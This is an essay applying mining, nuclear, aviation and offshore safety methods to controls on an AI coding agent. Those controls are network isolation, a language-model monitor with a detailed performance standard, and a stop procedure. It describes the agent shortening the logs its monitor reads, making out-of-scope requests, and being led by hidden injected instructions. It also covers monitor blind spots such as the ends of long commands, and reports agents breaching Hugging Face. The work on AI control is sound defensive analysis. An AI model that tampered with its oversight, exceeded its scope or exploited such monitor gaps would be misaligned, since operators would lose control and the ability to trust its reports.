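East Coast Coal applied these questions to the shearer's picks, the teeth that cut the coal. Blunt picks can cause enough friction to ignite gas, so keeping them sharp is a control. The water sprays also guard against ignition, and sharp picks do nothing about other risks, but East Coast Coal still classed them as critical because they work independently of the sprays. This seems generous, because if independence is enough, a team could call most of its well-designed controls critical, whereas ICMM wants a "critical few".

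ICMM also describes a vigorous debate about independence. One member of the group argued that no two controls at the same company are totally independent, because they all operate within one management system. The others saw merit in this but settled on a narrower meaning, under which the sprays are independent if they work whether or not the picks are sharp. That is good enough for choosing controls, though a shared cause could still disable both.

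Choosing the critical controls requires some judgement. ICMM says there is no one right answer, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Evaluating controls using function, type and criticality* says no single test decides it. The Authority's most useful question is whether the operation would still be acceptable without the control. The company could ask its managers whether they would let the agent run for a day without network isolation. If they say no, the isolation is critical. The Authority adds that losing several ordinary controls may be as bad as losing one critical control, so the company can't ignore the ordinary ones.

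ICMM also tells teams to drop a control from the critical list if they can't say what performance it needs or how to verify it. This is reasonable in a mine, where somebody can usually make a vague control precise. With AI, the rule could hide how heavily the company relies on the agent's own tendency to stay within its scope. That tendency is why the company sees 200 out-of-scope attempts a month and not 20,000. Nobody can write a standard for it that covers tasks the agent has never had, so under ICMM's rule it is not a critical control. But a new model could change it suddenly, so the company should record it as an assumption and track the number of attempts.

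The choice of critical controls also depends on how much each control relies on people. Safety professionals use a hierarchy of controls that puts removing the hazard at the top, engineered protection below it, and rules and personal care near the bottom. ICMM reproduces a version from the mining companies BHP Billiton and MMG that grades controls from level 1 to level 6. Controls that rely on individual skill can reach only level 3, those that people carry out within a well-managed system can reach level 5, and engineered controls can reach level 6. The scheme calls for level 5 or 6 controls for the most severe events.

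The company's stop procedure depends on the engineer on duty, so it needs a lot of support to reach level 5. The scheme requires a documented procedure, clear limits of authority, operators who are trained and periodically reassessed, and checks of the outcome. In practice, the engineer has to rehearse the stop and be allowed to order it without asking a manager.

The network isolation and the monitor both count as engineered controls because the scheme expressly includes automated IT controls. However, the scheme expects an engineered control to perform at a repeatable level. A monitor built on a language model may give a different result for the same command when the log it reads is longer. The company therefore shouldn't give the monitor a high grade just because it is software.

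All three of the company's controls are critical, as expected with so few. Knowing which failures each one can stop is more useful.

### Failures whose cause nobody has listed

In BHP Billiton and MMG's scheme, a tolerable risk has, as a rule of thumb, at least one adequate control for every cause. A team can check this by following the line from each cause on the bowtie diagram and looking for controls. But an unlisted cause has no line, so a bowtie with a serious gap can pass the check. To cover unlisted causes, the company has to tie some controls to something other than a cause.

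Nuclear operators learned the weakness of event-based emergency procedures from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. Each procedure dealt with a particular accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a leak of cooling water, so operators had to work out which accident they were facing before they knew which procedure to follow.

On the day of the accident, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it. The light on the control panel went out because the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the valve was still open. The operators watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. They expected a leak to lower the level, but it rose because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank. They concluded that there was too much water and cut back the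 emergency pumps. The reactor had shut down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and about half the core melted.

Together, the temperature and pressure readings showed that the cooling water was boiling. An operator could have acted on that without knowing about the valve. Symptom-based procedures start from such readings. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to reanalyse accidents, including those with several failures at once, and to rewrite their emergency procedures. In the procedures for Westinghouse reactors, operators monitor six safety functions, including keeping the chain reaction off, cooling the core and maintaining enough water. If a function is in danger, they restore it without first having to identify the accident. They still diagnose the accident if they can, because a procedure written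 for a known leak usually gives a smoother recovery.

This change took years. Engineers had to be confident that the short list of functions covered every way of damaging the core. This was easier because fuel melts only if heat builds up faster than the plant can remove it. Plants also needed new instruments. Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel and no display of how close the water was to boiling. The prescribed actions had to be safe in many different accidents, and operators had to practise them on simulators.

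Bloomfield and Rushby generalise the idea as a "viability domain", a region of operation in which a system stays safe. For a reactor, a few limits on pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity define the region, and engineers can enforce them without modelling everything that happens inside the core. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to checking an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

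The company can do something similar by tying a control to the top event, an action on a system outside the agent's authorised scope. Suppose it puts one checkpoint in front of its customer database and another at the outer edge of its network. Each blocks any request made on the agent's behalf unless it carries the number of a task whose scope includes the target system. The build service has to pass on the task number when it runs a job for the agent. The checkpoint would then block an out-of-scope action whether the agent had misread a document, followed an outsider's instructions or done something nobody has thought of. As at the nuclear plants, this needs new equipment. The build service may not currently record whose job it is running.

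Unlike a reactor, which does not alter its own gauges, the agent shortened the logs that its monitor relied on. The company therefore has to keep everything the checkpoints read, including the list of tasks and their scopes, beyond the agent's reach. The company also cannot rely on the laws of physics, as a reactor's operators can, to confirm that it is monitoring the right things. An agent that writes faulty code within its authorised scope would pass every checkpoint, and the company would need a separate bowtie for that. The approach is even harder to apply to a chatbot that advises the public, because there is no single place where a simple check could recognise harmful advice.

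### Limiting what the agent can reach

A company can also limit what the agent is able to do, whatever its reasons. It could restrict the agent's build jobs to the same approved addresses as the agent, so that the agent can't use the build service to get around its isolation. It could issue access keys that expire at the end of each task. It could also deny the agent permission to change the logs, the monitor's settings or the approved list. This last limit would have prevented the failure in which the agent shortened the logs to reduce storage costs, even if nobody had foreseen it. It would be somewhat less convenient, since a programmer who wants shorter logs would have to make the change by hand.

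The UK Civil Aviation Authority distinguishes elimination, which removes a threat, from prevention, which keeps an existing threat from developing into the top event. Taking away a permission is close to elimination. If the agent has no way to change the logs, its attempts to change them will fail, however frequent or clever they are.

These limits cover only the routes that the company knows about, but a list of routes is easier to complete than a list of causes. If the approved list contains 40 addresses, an engineer can work out what each of the 40 services could do on the agent's behalf. The engineer may get some answers wrong but can finish the review, whereas nobody could review everything that might lead the agent to make a bad request.

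### Preparing for failure on the right of the bowtie

Controls on the right of the bowtie act after the top event, when its cause matters less. Nuclear engineers give them an explicit place in defence in depth, the practice of layering protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The usual nuclear scheme has five levels, which are meant to prevent abnormal operation, correct it when it occurs, control accidents with dedicated safety systems, limit the damage if those systems are not enough, and protect people outside the plant. Planners at the last two levels assume that the earlier levels have failed, and they don't need to know exactly how.

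The company's only control on the right is the stop procedure, which begins with an alert from the monitor. If the monitor misses an out-of-scope action, the engineer on duty may never hear about it, so an unlisted failure could get past both controls at once. The company needs at least one other source of alarm, such as the checkpoints or a count of records leaving the database.

Other measures limit harm without an alarm, regardless of why the agent went wrong. Suppose the company caps exports of customer records at 1,000 an hour. If somebody takes half an hour to notice a problem and stop the agent, the agent can export at most about 500 records. Backups that the agent has no permission to delete let the company restore lost or corrupted data.

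Recovery has limits too. A backup can restore deleted records but can't undo a data theft. Bloomfield and Rushby think that learning and recovering from failures suits new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but doesn't directly apply when the harm would be irreversible or have serious consequences for society. Stopping the system doesn't always make it safe either. A failed train is usually safe once it halts, but the reactor at Three Mile Island was not safe after it shut down, and a script the agent started may keep running after the agent stops.

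### Guarding AI with simpler parts

The checkpoint is a guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. They argue for guards because critical systems need a high level of confidence. The classical approach typically aims for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't show that a system meets this target, and engineers have little other evidence for a learned system.

Engineers have long had to use commercial programs, or programs of unknown history, inside critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their methods for AI are very similar to those developed for such software. This precedent is useful even without an understanding of how AI models reason, because a model that nobody understands needs external protection, just as an old program that nobody can inspect does.

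One objection is that a guard for open-ended work has to be nearly as complicated as the AI it guards. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to delete the test databases that nobody uses any more, and the agent issues a command to delete one database. Judging whether the command is right requires knowing which databases count as test databases, whether anybody still uses this one, and what the programmer would have wanted in a doubtful case. A guard can't do this with a few fixed limits. The company could use a language model as the guard, as it does for its monitor, but then it would have another learned system that it doesn't fully understand.

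Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this objection and respond to it with layers of guards. They also say that fault tolerance, which includes guards, depends on well-defined requirements, because without them nobody can recognise that the system has entered an unsafe state. A self-driving car has a fairly clear requirement, "do not hit anything", even if detecting the obstacle is hard. "Delete only what the programmer would want deleted" lacks that clarity, and adding another layer of guards does not clarify it.

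Given this objection, the company can't expect a simple guard to enforce everything it wants from its agent, but simple guards can still enforce narrower requirements. A checkpoint can block a request to the customer database without understanding the task, and another simple program can block the deletion of any database that has no recent backup. The company gets the most from guards if it writes some of its requirements so that a simple program can enforce them, even if this means blocking some harmless actions. The monitor or a person has to make the remaining judgements, and the company should not claim the same confidence in those.

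A simple guard can also enforce the wrong requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to build the system to its specification. They attribute the failures that have occurred to safety requirements that missed some hazards. In their example, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company's checkpoint could also cause trouble if it stopped the agent halfway through moving customer records.

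### A table with a row for the unlisted cause

The company can combine all this in a table, with its failures as rows and its controls as columns. The table below shows the three original controls, before the company adds any checkpoints or new limits. It includes the build service as a failure because the company has now found it.

| Failure | Network isolation | Monitor | Stop and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
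| The agent takes a wrong server name from an old document | Blocks it unless the server is on the approved list | Should recognise it | Limits the harm after an alert |
| The agent runs an old script that uses a live database | Does not help if the database is at an approved address | Should recognise it | Limits the harm after an alert |
| An outsider hides instructions in a document | Blocks direct connections to unapproved addresses | May recognise it, unless the outsider disguises the action | Limits the harm after an alert |
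| The build service carries out an out-of-scope action for the agent | Does not help | May recognise it, now that engineers can tell it what to look for | Limits the harm if the engineer also stops the job |
| Cause not listed | Blocks direct connections to unapproved addresses | Might recognise it, but the company cannot rely on this | Helps only if somebody notices |

Without the last row, the monitor looks like the company's best control. It has some chance of stopping every listed failure, while the isolation does nothing to stop two of the four. A team that ranked controls by the number of causes they cover, as one of ICMM's questions encourages, would put the monitor first and might devote most of its effort to it.

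The ranking changes in the last row. Network isolation is the only control the company can rely on against an unlisted cause, and it works only for direct connections. The monitor may well catch some unfamiliar failures, because a language model can recognise things nobody described to it in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed rule, but the company can't say how often the monitor will catch such failures, and the stop procedure depends on the monitor for its alerts.

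Civil aircraft designers have a stricter rule for such cases: no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure (Bloomfield and Rushby). The company would break this rule if an outside connection could cause a catastrophe, because one wrong entry in the approved list could remove the only dependable control in the last row.

The checkpoints would back up the isolation on connections that leave the company's network, and would also catch an unlisted action that reached the customer database through an approved service. But some systems inside the network would still have no checkpoint in front of them. If one of these is on the approved list but outside the scope of the agent's task, the monitor would still be the only control that might stop the agent before it acts.

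## Setting performance standards for each control

For some systems inside the company's network, only the monitor can stop the agent before it acts, so the company has to decide how well the monitor must work. So far it has said only that the monitor reads each action and holds back any that looks out of scope. That description fits a monitor that catches half of the out-of-scope actions as well as one that catches nearly all of them, so an inspector needs a performance standard to tell whether the monitor is good enough.

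### An action, a value and a stop level

ICMM tells teams to write down what a control is for, then state the performance it needs as an action and a value. One of its examples is a bund, the low wall around a storage tank that catches spills. The bund must hold (the action) 90,000 litres (the value), which is 110% of the tank's volume and can be checked with a tape measure.

Most controls don't have such an obvious value. East Coast Coal wants the shearer's picks to be sharp enough to prevent sparking, but nobody can judge that by eye at the start of a shift. So its inspectors hold each pick against a template with numbered markers, and the crew replaces any pick whose profile doesn't fall between markers 3 and 5.

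ICMM also asks for a level of performance at which people must stop work, change the operation or improve the control. For the picks, that level is 5% of inspections showing wear beyond the limit. It is best to choose this number before work starts, because a manager with a deadline can usually find a reason to treat a bad result as an exception.

### What offshore operators specify

NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, describes a more detailed practice in *Control measures and performance standards* (2025). It advises operators to begin with the control's aim. For example, a gas detection system might have to detect any gas at all, or only gas concentrated enough to explode. The operator also has to decide whether the standard applies to a single detector, the whole system or both, and then consider six properties, though not every control needs a requirement for each.

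| Property | Meaning | Offshore example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What the control must do | In an emergency, the pressure in the process equipment falls to 6.5 bar within 12 minutes |
| Availability | The share of time it is able to work | A firewater pump is ready for 8,585 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 98% |
| Reliability | How likely it is to keep working for a given time | The operator tracks the average time between failures |
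| Survivability | Whether it still works during the accident | A refuge for the crew stays intact for one hour |
| Dependency | What else it needs in order to work | The pressure falls in time only if the blowdown valves open and the isolation valves don't leak |
| Compatibility | Whether it fits with the other equipment and controls | New cables follow a different colour scheme from the old ones, which could confuse an electrician |

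Availability and reliability are easy to confuse. If a maintenance crew gets faster at repairing a fire pump that keeps breaking down, the pump is available for more of the year but fails just as often, so it is no more likely to run through a long fire without failing.

A good standard also counts a control as failed while there is still time to act. In an example from NOPSEMA's *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025), a platform must always have two firewater pumps available, each able to supply all the water needed. If one fails to start in a weekly test, the operator must treat the system as impaired, even though the other pump could still supply enough water on its own.

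Australian law allows performance standards for people and procedures as well as equipment, and the company could set one for its stop procedure. It might require the engineer on duty to halt the agent within five minutes of an alert, at any hour, and to cancel all the agent's keys within another five. NOPSEMA counts the ability to handle unforeseen circumstances as part of competence, so some of the company's drills should involve a failure the engineer has never seen.

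### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a safety function must be. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, engineers choose the level after a hazard and risk analysis has shown what protection the equipment needs.

NOPSEMA describes a vessel that can burst if someone overfills it and the contents expand on a hot day. The operator adds a trip, a device that stops the pump when the level gets too high. Suppose that without the trip someone would overfill the vessel once in ten years, and the operator will accept one overfill in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it in SIL 2.

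| Level | Chance of failure on demand, if people need the function at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if they need it more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

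The third column is the right one for a monitor that catches 99% of out-of-scope actions, because the monitor is needed often. The second column, which would put its miss rate of 1 in 100 on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, is for functions that people rarely need. If all 200 monthly attempts reach the monitor, it misses two a month, or one every 365 hours. The third column allows a SIL 1 function at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), so the monitor fails roughly 270 times too often for even the lowest level. This comparison is somewhat harsh because many of those misses would do little harm, but the company certainly shouldn't call its monitor SIL 1.

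### Random and systematic failures

The probabilities in the table apply only to random hardware failures, which Khlaaf distinguishes from systematic software failures. A relay in the trip wears out at random, at a rate engineers can measure. But if a programmer entered the wrong maximum level for the vessel, the trip will fail every time someone overfills the vessel, and so will every other trip with the same program.

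Rausand says in *System Reliability Theory* that the designers of a protection layer must deal with both random hardware faults and systematic faults. However, Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that safety standards apply target failure probabilities only to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic. A "SIL 3" label on a program therefore doesn't mean that anyone has measured its failure rate.

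Some systematic failures look random. In an example from Khlaaf, two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. The flaw is always there, but it causes a failure only under certain timing. Similarly, if the monitor doesn't check the end of very long commands, it will miss out-of-scope actions as often as the agent happens to put them there.

The company can measure how often this happens, but the rate depends on the commands as much as on the monitor. The rate could change suddenly if programmers started giving the agent longer jobs, and an outsider who knew of the weakness could exploit it every time. A relay's failure rate is much more stable. So when the company says its monitor catches 99% of out-of-scope actions, it has to specify the mix of actions.

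### Demanding rigour when the faults are unknown

Nobody can set a failure rate for undiscovered faults, so software standards require careful development instead. IEC 61508 has tables of measures for each step of development at each SIL. The aviation standard DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C, their tests must run every statement in the program, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

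These measures can reveal faults that nobody has listed. For example, if tests written from the requirements never run a particular line of code, the engineers have either forgotten a test or built something the requirements don't ask for. They can learn this without having to guess how the line might fail.

The objection is that rigour is only a proxy for safety, since a developer could meet every objective and still deliver a dangerous program. Adler and Klaes add that the standards define no way to assess how effective the software measures are, so nobody can say how much a higher level improves safety.

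The best reply is the aviation record that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, in which no accident has resulted from software departing from its specification. This is good evidence that the process works for aircraft software, though cautious designs and experienced engineers may deserve some of the credit. The record also provides little evidence about hazards that the requirements missed, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Rigour seems a reasonable proxy when a new system closely resembles the ones in this record.

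A monitor built on a language model does not resemble them. Nobody can trace its numerical weights back to requirements. Engineers also learn little from test coverage, because a single input runs nearly every line of a neural network's code. Adler and Klaes consider adding tables of measures for AI to the existing standards. The new measures would have to be as effective as the old ones at the same SIL, but this is hard to ensure because nobody knows how effective the old ones are. They also note that models for common classification tasks typically got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, even after the usual precautions. That was in 2022, but the company's 99%, or 1 failure in 100, is still within this range. SIL 4 allows at most 1 in 10,000.

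The company can treat the two parts of its monitor differently. One part is an ordinary program that receives each action, waits for the model's output, and then blocks the action or lets it run. The company can develop this program with the rigour of the older standards. For the model inside it, the company needs measured results. Good working habits, such as keeping the test cases away from the people who tune the model, support those measurements but can't replace them.

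According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wants international standards to include "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". Such baselines would make developers easier to compare, but unless they also specified the results the safeguards must achieve, they would have the weakness that Adler and Klaes found in the older standards.

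### A standard for the monitor

The monitor is meant to hold back every action on a system outside the task's authorised scope before the action runs. The table gives a full standard for the monitor. The numbers are illustrative, but the company would need to set a value for each.

| Entry | Requirement | Does it still mean something for unlisted failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor reads every action in 100% of the sessions in which the agent can run commands | Yes |
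| Detection | It flags and holds back at least 99% of out-of-scope actions in the test set, and at least 95% of each listed kind | No |
| False alarms | It holds back at most 1 in 1,000 actions that are within scope | Yes, while the agent's tasks stay similar |
| Delay | It gives 99% of its verdicts within five seconds, no action runs before its verdict, and alerts arrive within a minute | Yes, except that a missed action produces no alert |
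| Unfamiliar failures | It flags at least 80% of out-of-scope actions of kinds that its builders have not seen | Partly |
| Overload | If the monitor is down or its queue is full, all actions wait, and after ten minutes the agent halts | Yes |
| Tampering | The agent has no permission to change the monitor, its settings or its records, and text addressed to the monitor does not change a verdict | Yes for the permissions, partly for the text |
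| Dependencies | The monitor has a complete log of the past 30 days and the current list of scopes, and holds back everything if either is incomplete | Yes |
| Stop level | The company halts the agent if detection falls below 97%, if any session runs unread, or if an out-of-scope action of an unlisted kind gets through | Partly, because someone has to notice the action |

The detection entry sets a minimum for each kind of case because a monitor can have a high average and still miss many cases of one kind. Suppose the test set has 950 cases of wrong server names and old scripts, and 50 cases of hidden instructions from an outsider. A monitor that flags all of the 950 and 40 of the 50 scores 99%, yet it misses one in five deliberate attacks.

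The limit on false alarms has to be much stricter than the limit on missed detections, because most of the agent's actions are harmless. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a month and 200 are out of scope, the monitor should flag at least 198 of those. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 998 harmless actions. Only one alert in six would be real, and tired engineers might approve every flagged action. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would flag about 100 harmless actions, and about two-thirds of alerts would be real.

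Full coverage costs money. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, which is close to the coverage entry in the table. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing cost of this monitoring at about 20%. The company should budget for a similar cost for its own monitoring, or someone will eventually propose reading only a sample of sessions to save money.

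The overload entry serves much the same purpose as an availability figure offshore. If the monitor were available 98% of the time, like NOPSEMA's firewater pump, it would be down for 175 hours a year. If actions ran unread during those hours, about four out-of-scope attempts a month would pass without any check, twice as many as the monitor misses when it is working. If the actions wait instead, the company loses working time. Offshore engineers do much the same when they design blowdown valves to fail open, so that a broken valve releases the pressure. The company has to make sure that jobs such as moving customer records can pause safely halfway.

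For unfamiliar failures, a second team could invent kinds of out-of-scope action and keep them secret from the people who build the monitor. The required detection rate is lower for these, at 80%, because a standard has to be achievable. This test measures only how well the monitor detects failures that the company's own staff can invent, and others may be harder to detect. But without it, the builders would have a strong incentive to tune the monitor to the listed kinds, and nobody would notice if it got worse at detecting the rest.

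People can check most of the entries marked "yes" without recognising an out-of-scope action. For example, when the agent shortened the logs to save storage, a monitor that met the standard for dependencies would have held back every action as soon as the log fell below 30 days, even though no one had foreseen the problem.

These entries aren't enough by themselves, because a monitor that read every action and instantly approved it would do very well on coverage, delay and false alarms. The company can have some confidence that the monitor is running and reading actions, but it has much weaker grounds for believing that the monitor judges unfamiliar actions correctly.

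The stop level leaves a gap between 99%, where the monitor fails its standard, and 97%, where the company halts the agent. At 97%, six attempts a month would get past the monitor. NOPSEMA's *Operational Risk Assessment* suggests that operators should consider stopping work when a control misses its standard, and should have a system for assessing the risk and adding temporary controls until the original one works fully again. In this gap, the company could limit the agent to test servers until somebody repairs the monitor.

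### What AI developers publish

The company derived its 99% figure from the harm it was prepared to tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that older industries also start from limits on harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

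AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies one from the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

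Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who might want to attack. They add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when developers don't tie them to concrete accidents. I think they are right, but capability thresholds are still useful because a developer can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, whereas nobody can yet calculate a trustworthy yearly probability of disaster. Capability thresholds are therefore a sensible way to decide when a model needs more controls, but they don't specify how well those controls must work.

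Ziosi and colleagues also criticise the use of "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Developers choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or their competitors' models. If every developer accepts slightly more risk than the last release posed, total risk can keep rising without anyone exceeding a limit. The company would make the same mistake if it accepted each new monitor because it was only one percentage point worse than the last.

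Stelling and colleagues also found the risk tolerances in developers' policies vague. These policies may improve. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

### Pairing the risk with the control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting capability thresholds to standards for controls. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability of a stated amount of harm per year. It then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, tracks the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around the safeguards each month, tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold.

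*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must protect it from theft at "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. The coding agent shows how, if we treat the monitor as the only control:

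attempts per month × share that the monitor misses ≤ out-of-scope actions tolerated per month

With 200 attempts a month and a tolerance of two, the monitor can miss at most 1% of them. Suppose the company switches to a new model that makes 600 attempts a month. The monitor can now miss only 0.33%, so the required detection rate rises from 99% to about 99.7%. If the company can't raise the monitor's detection rate above 99%, it has to give the agent less to do or openly accept six out-of-scope actions a month. Campos and colleagues think frontier developers are usually in this position, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks and the main thing a developer can adjust is the model's capability.

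This is a clear improvement on a capability threshold alone, because it gives the control a numerical standard and a reason for it. The difficulty is in the risk model that connects the two indicators. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such quantitative links are still hard to establish, and would estimate some of them by surveying experts. They also think that regulators, rather than the company that profits from the system, should ideally set the tolerance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

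A risk model can also leave something out. For example, Campos and colleagues mention AI models that accept very long inputs. An analyst might have assumed that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon only by using knowledge from its training, but a user can now supply the knowledge in the request. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to look for risks without a fixed list, and developers to revise the risk model when testers find something new.

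The coding agent's formula has the same gap. If ten attempts a month beyond the 200 succeed by a route nobody has listed, the true number of out-of-scope actions is twelve, but the company's figures still show two.

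## Counting several controls together

The coding agent's formula treated the monitor as the only control, but the company also has network isolation. Adding a second control is the usual way to guard against failures that nobody has listed, and this is the idea behind defence in depth. If the monitor misses an action for a reason its builders didn't foresee, the isolation may still block it, because it only compares an address with a list.

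Counting several controls together works only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. Engineers use the terms common-cause and common-mode failure when one shared cause makes several controls fail. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

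### Two controls on the coding agent

Suppose that all 200 monthly attempts are direct connections to unapproved addresses, so both controls ought to stop every one, and that each control fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, a miss by the monitor doesn't make a failure of the isolation any more likely. The chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 attempts. The agent makes 2,400 attempts a year, so about 0.24 a year get past both controls, or one every four years.

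Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables the other control too. Engineers call this share the beta factor, or β. The controls can now fail together from the shared cause (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001) or by coincidence, each for its own reason (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for each control, so 0.009² for both):

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

This is about 1.08 in 1,000, or 2.6 attempts a year, eleven times as many as before. Coincidence accounts for only 0.2 of the 2.6. The model is a simplification here. It suits two identical pumps better than an address filter and a language model, which may fail at different rates and for mostly different reasons.

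| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Attempts a year that get past both controls |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 9.7 |

Even a β of 0.01 doubles the result. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, based on rather little data. This range should not be assumed to apply to AI controls, but it shows how much a small proportion of shared failures can matter.

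Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant when engineers improve the controls. Suppose the company makes each control ten times as reliable, so that it fails once in 1,000 attempts. If β stays at 0.1, only about 0.24 attempts a year get past both controls. But the company may have removed only the failures unique to each control. In the worst case, every remaining failure is shared and 2.4 attempts a year still get through, so the company would have spent a lot of money for almost no gain. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which case is closer to the truth.

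### Programs that people wrote separately

Building controls separately seems a good way to avoid shared failures. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the programs run, and the output is chosen by majority vote. Engineers usually calculated the reliability of this method by assuming that the programs fail independently.

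Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

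The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Using programmers from different universities didn't prevent this. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

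Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If testing works that way, β would rise as engineers improved their controls, as Littlewood feared.

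The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson therefore claimed only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that the method never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same task to AI (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains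 them.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 cases. Outvoting it is still a benefit, since a developer may not know beforehand which program is the bad one. But voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

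### Why separate work produces the same failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how such failures can arise without any contact between programmers. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on that input. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on the input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

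chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the square of the average difficulty. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so in this model the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

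Suppose the company has two teams build two monitors without contact. Both monitors always catch out-of-scope actions in 96% of cases. The other 4% are hard, perhaps because the commands are very long, and each monitor has a one in four chance of missing them. Each monitor then misses 1% of attempts overall. The chance that both miss is

0.04 × 0.25² = 0.0025

or 1 in 400, which is 25 times the figure for independent monitors. No fault has spread from one monitor to the other. A miss by one is simply a sign that the command was hard, and therefore that the other may miss it too.

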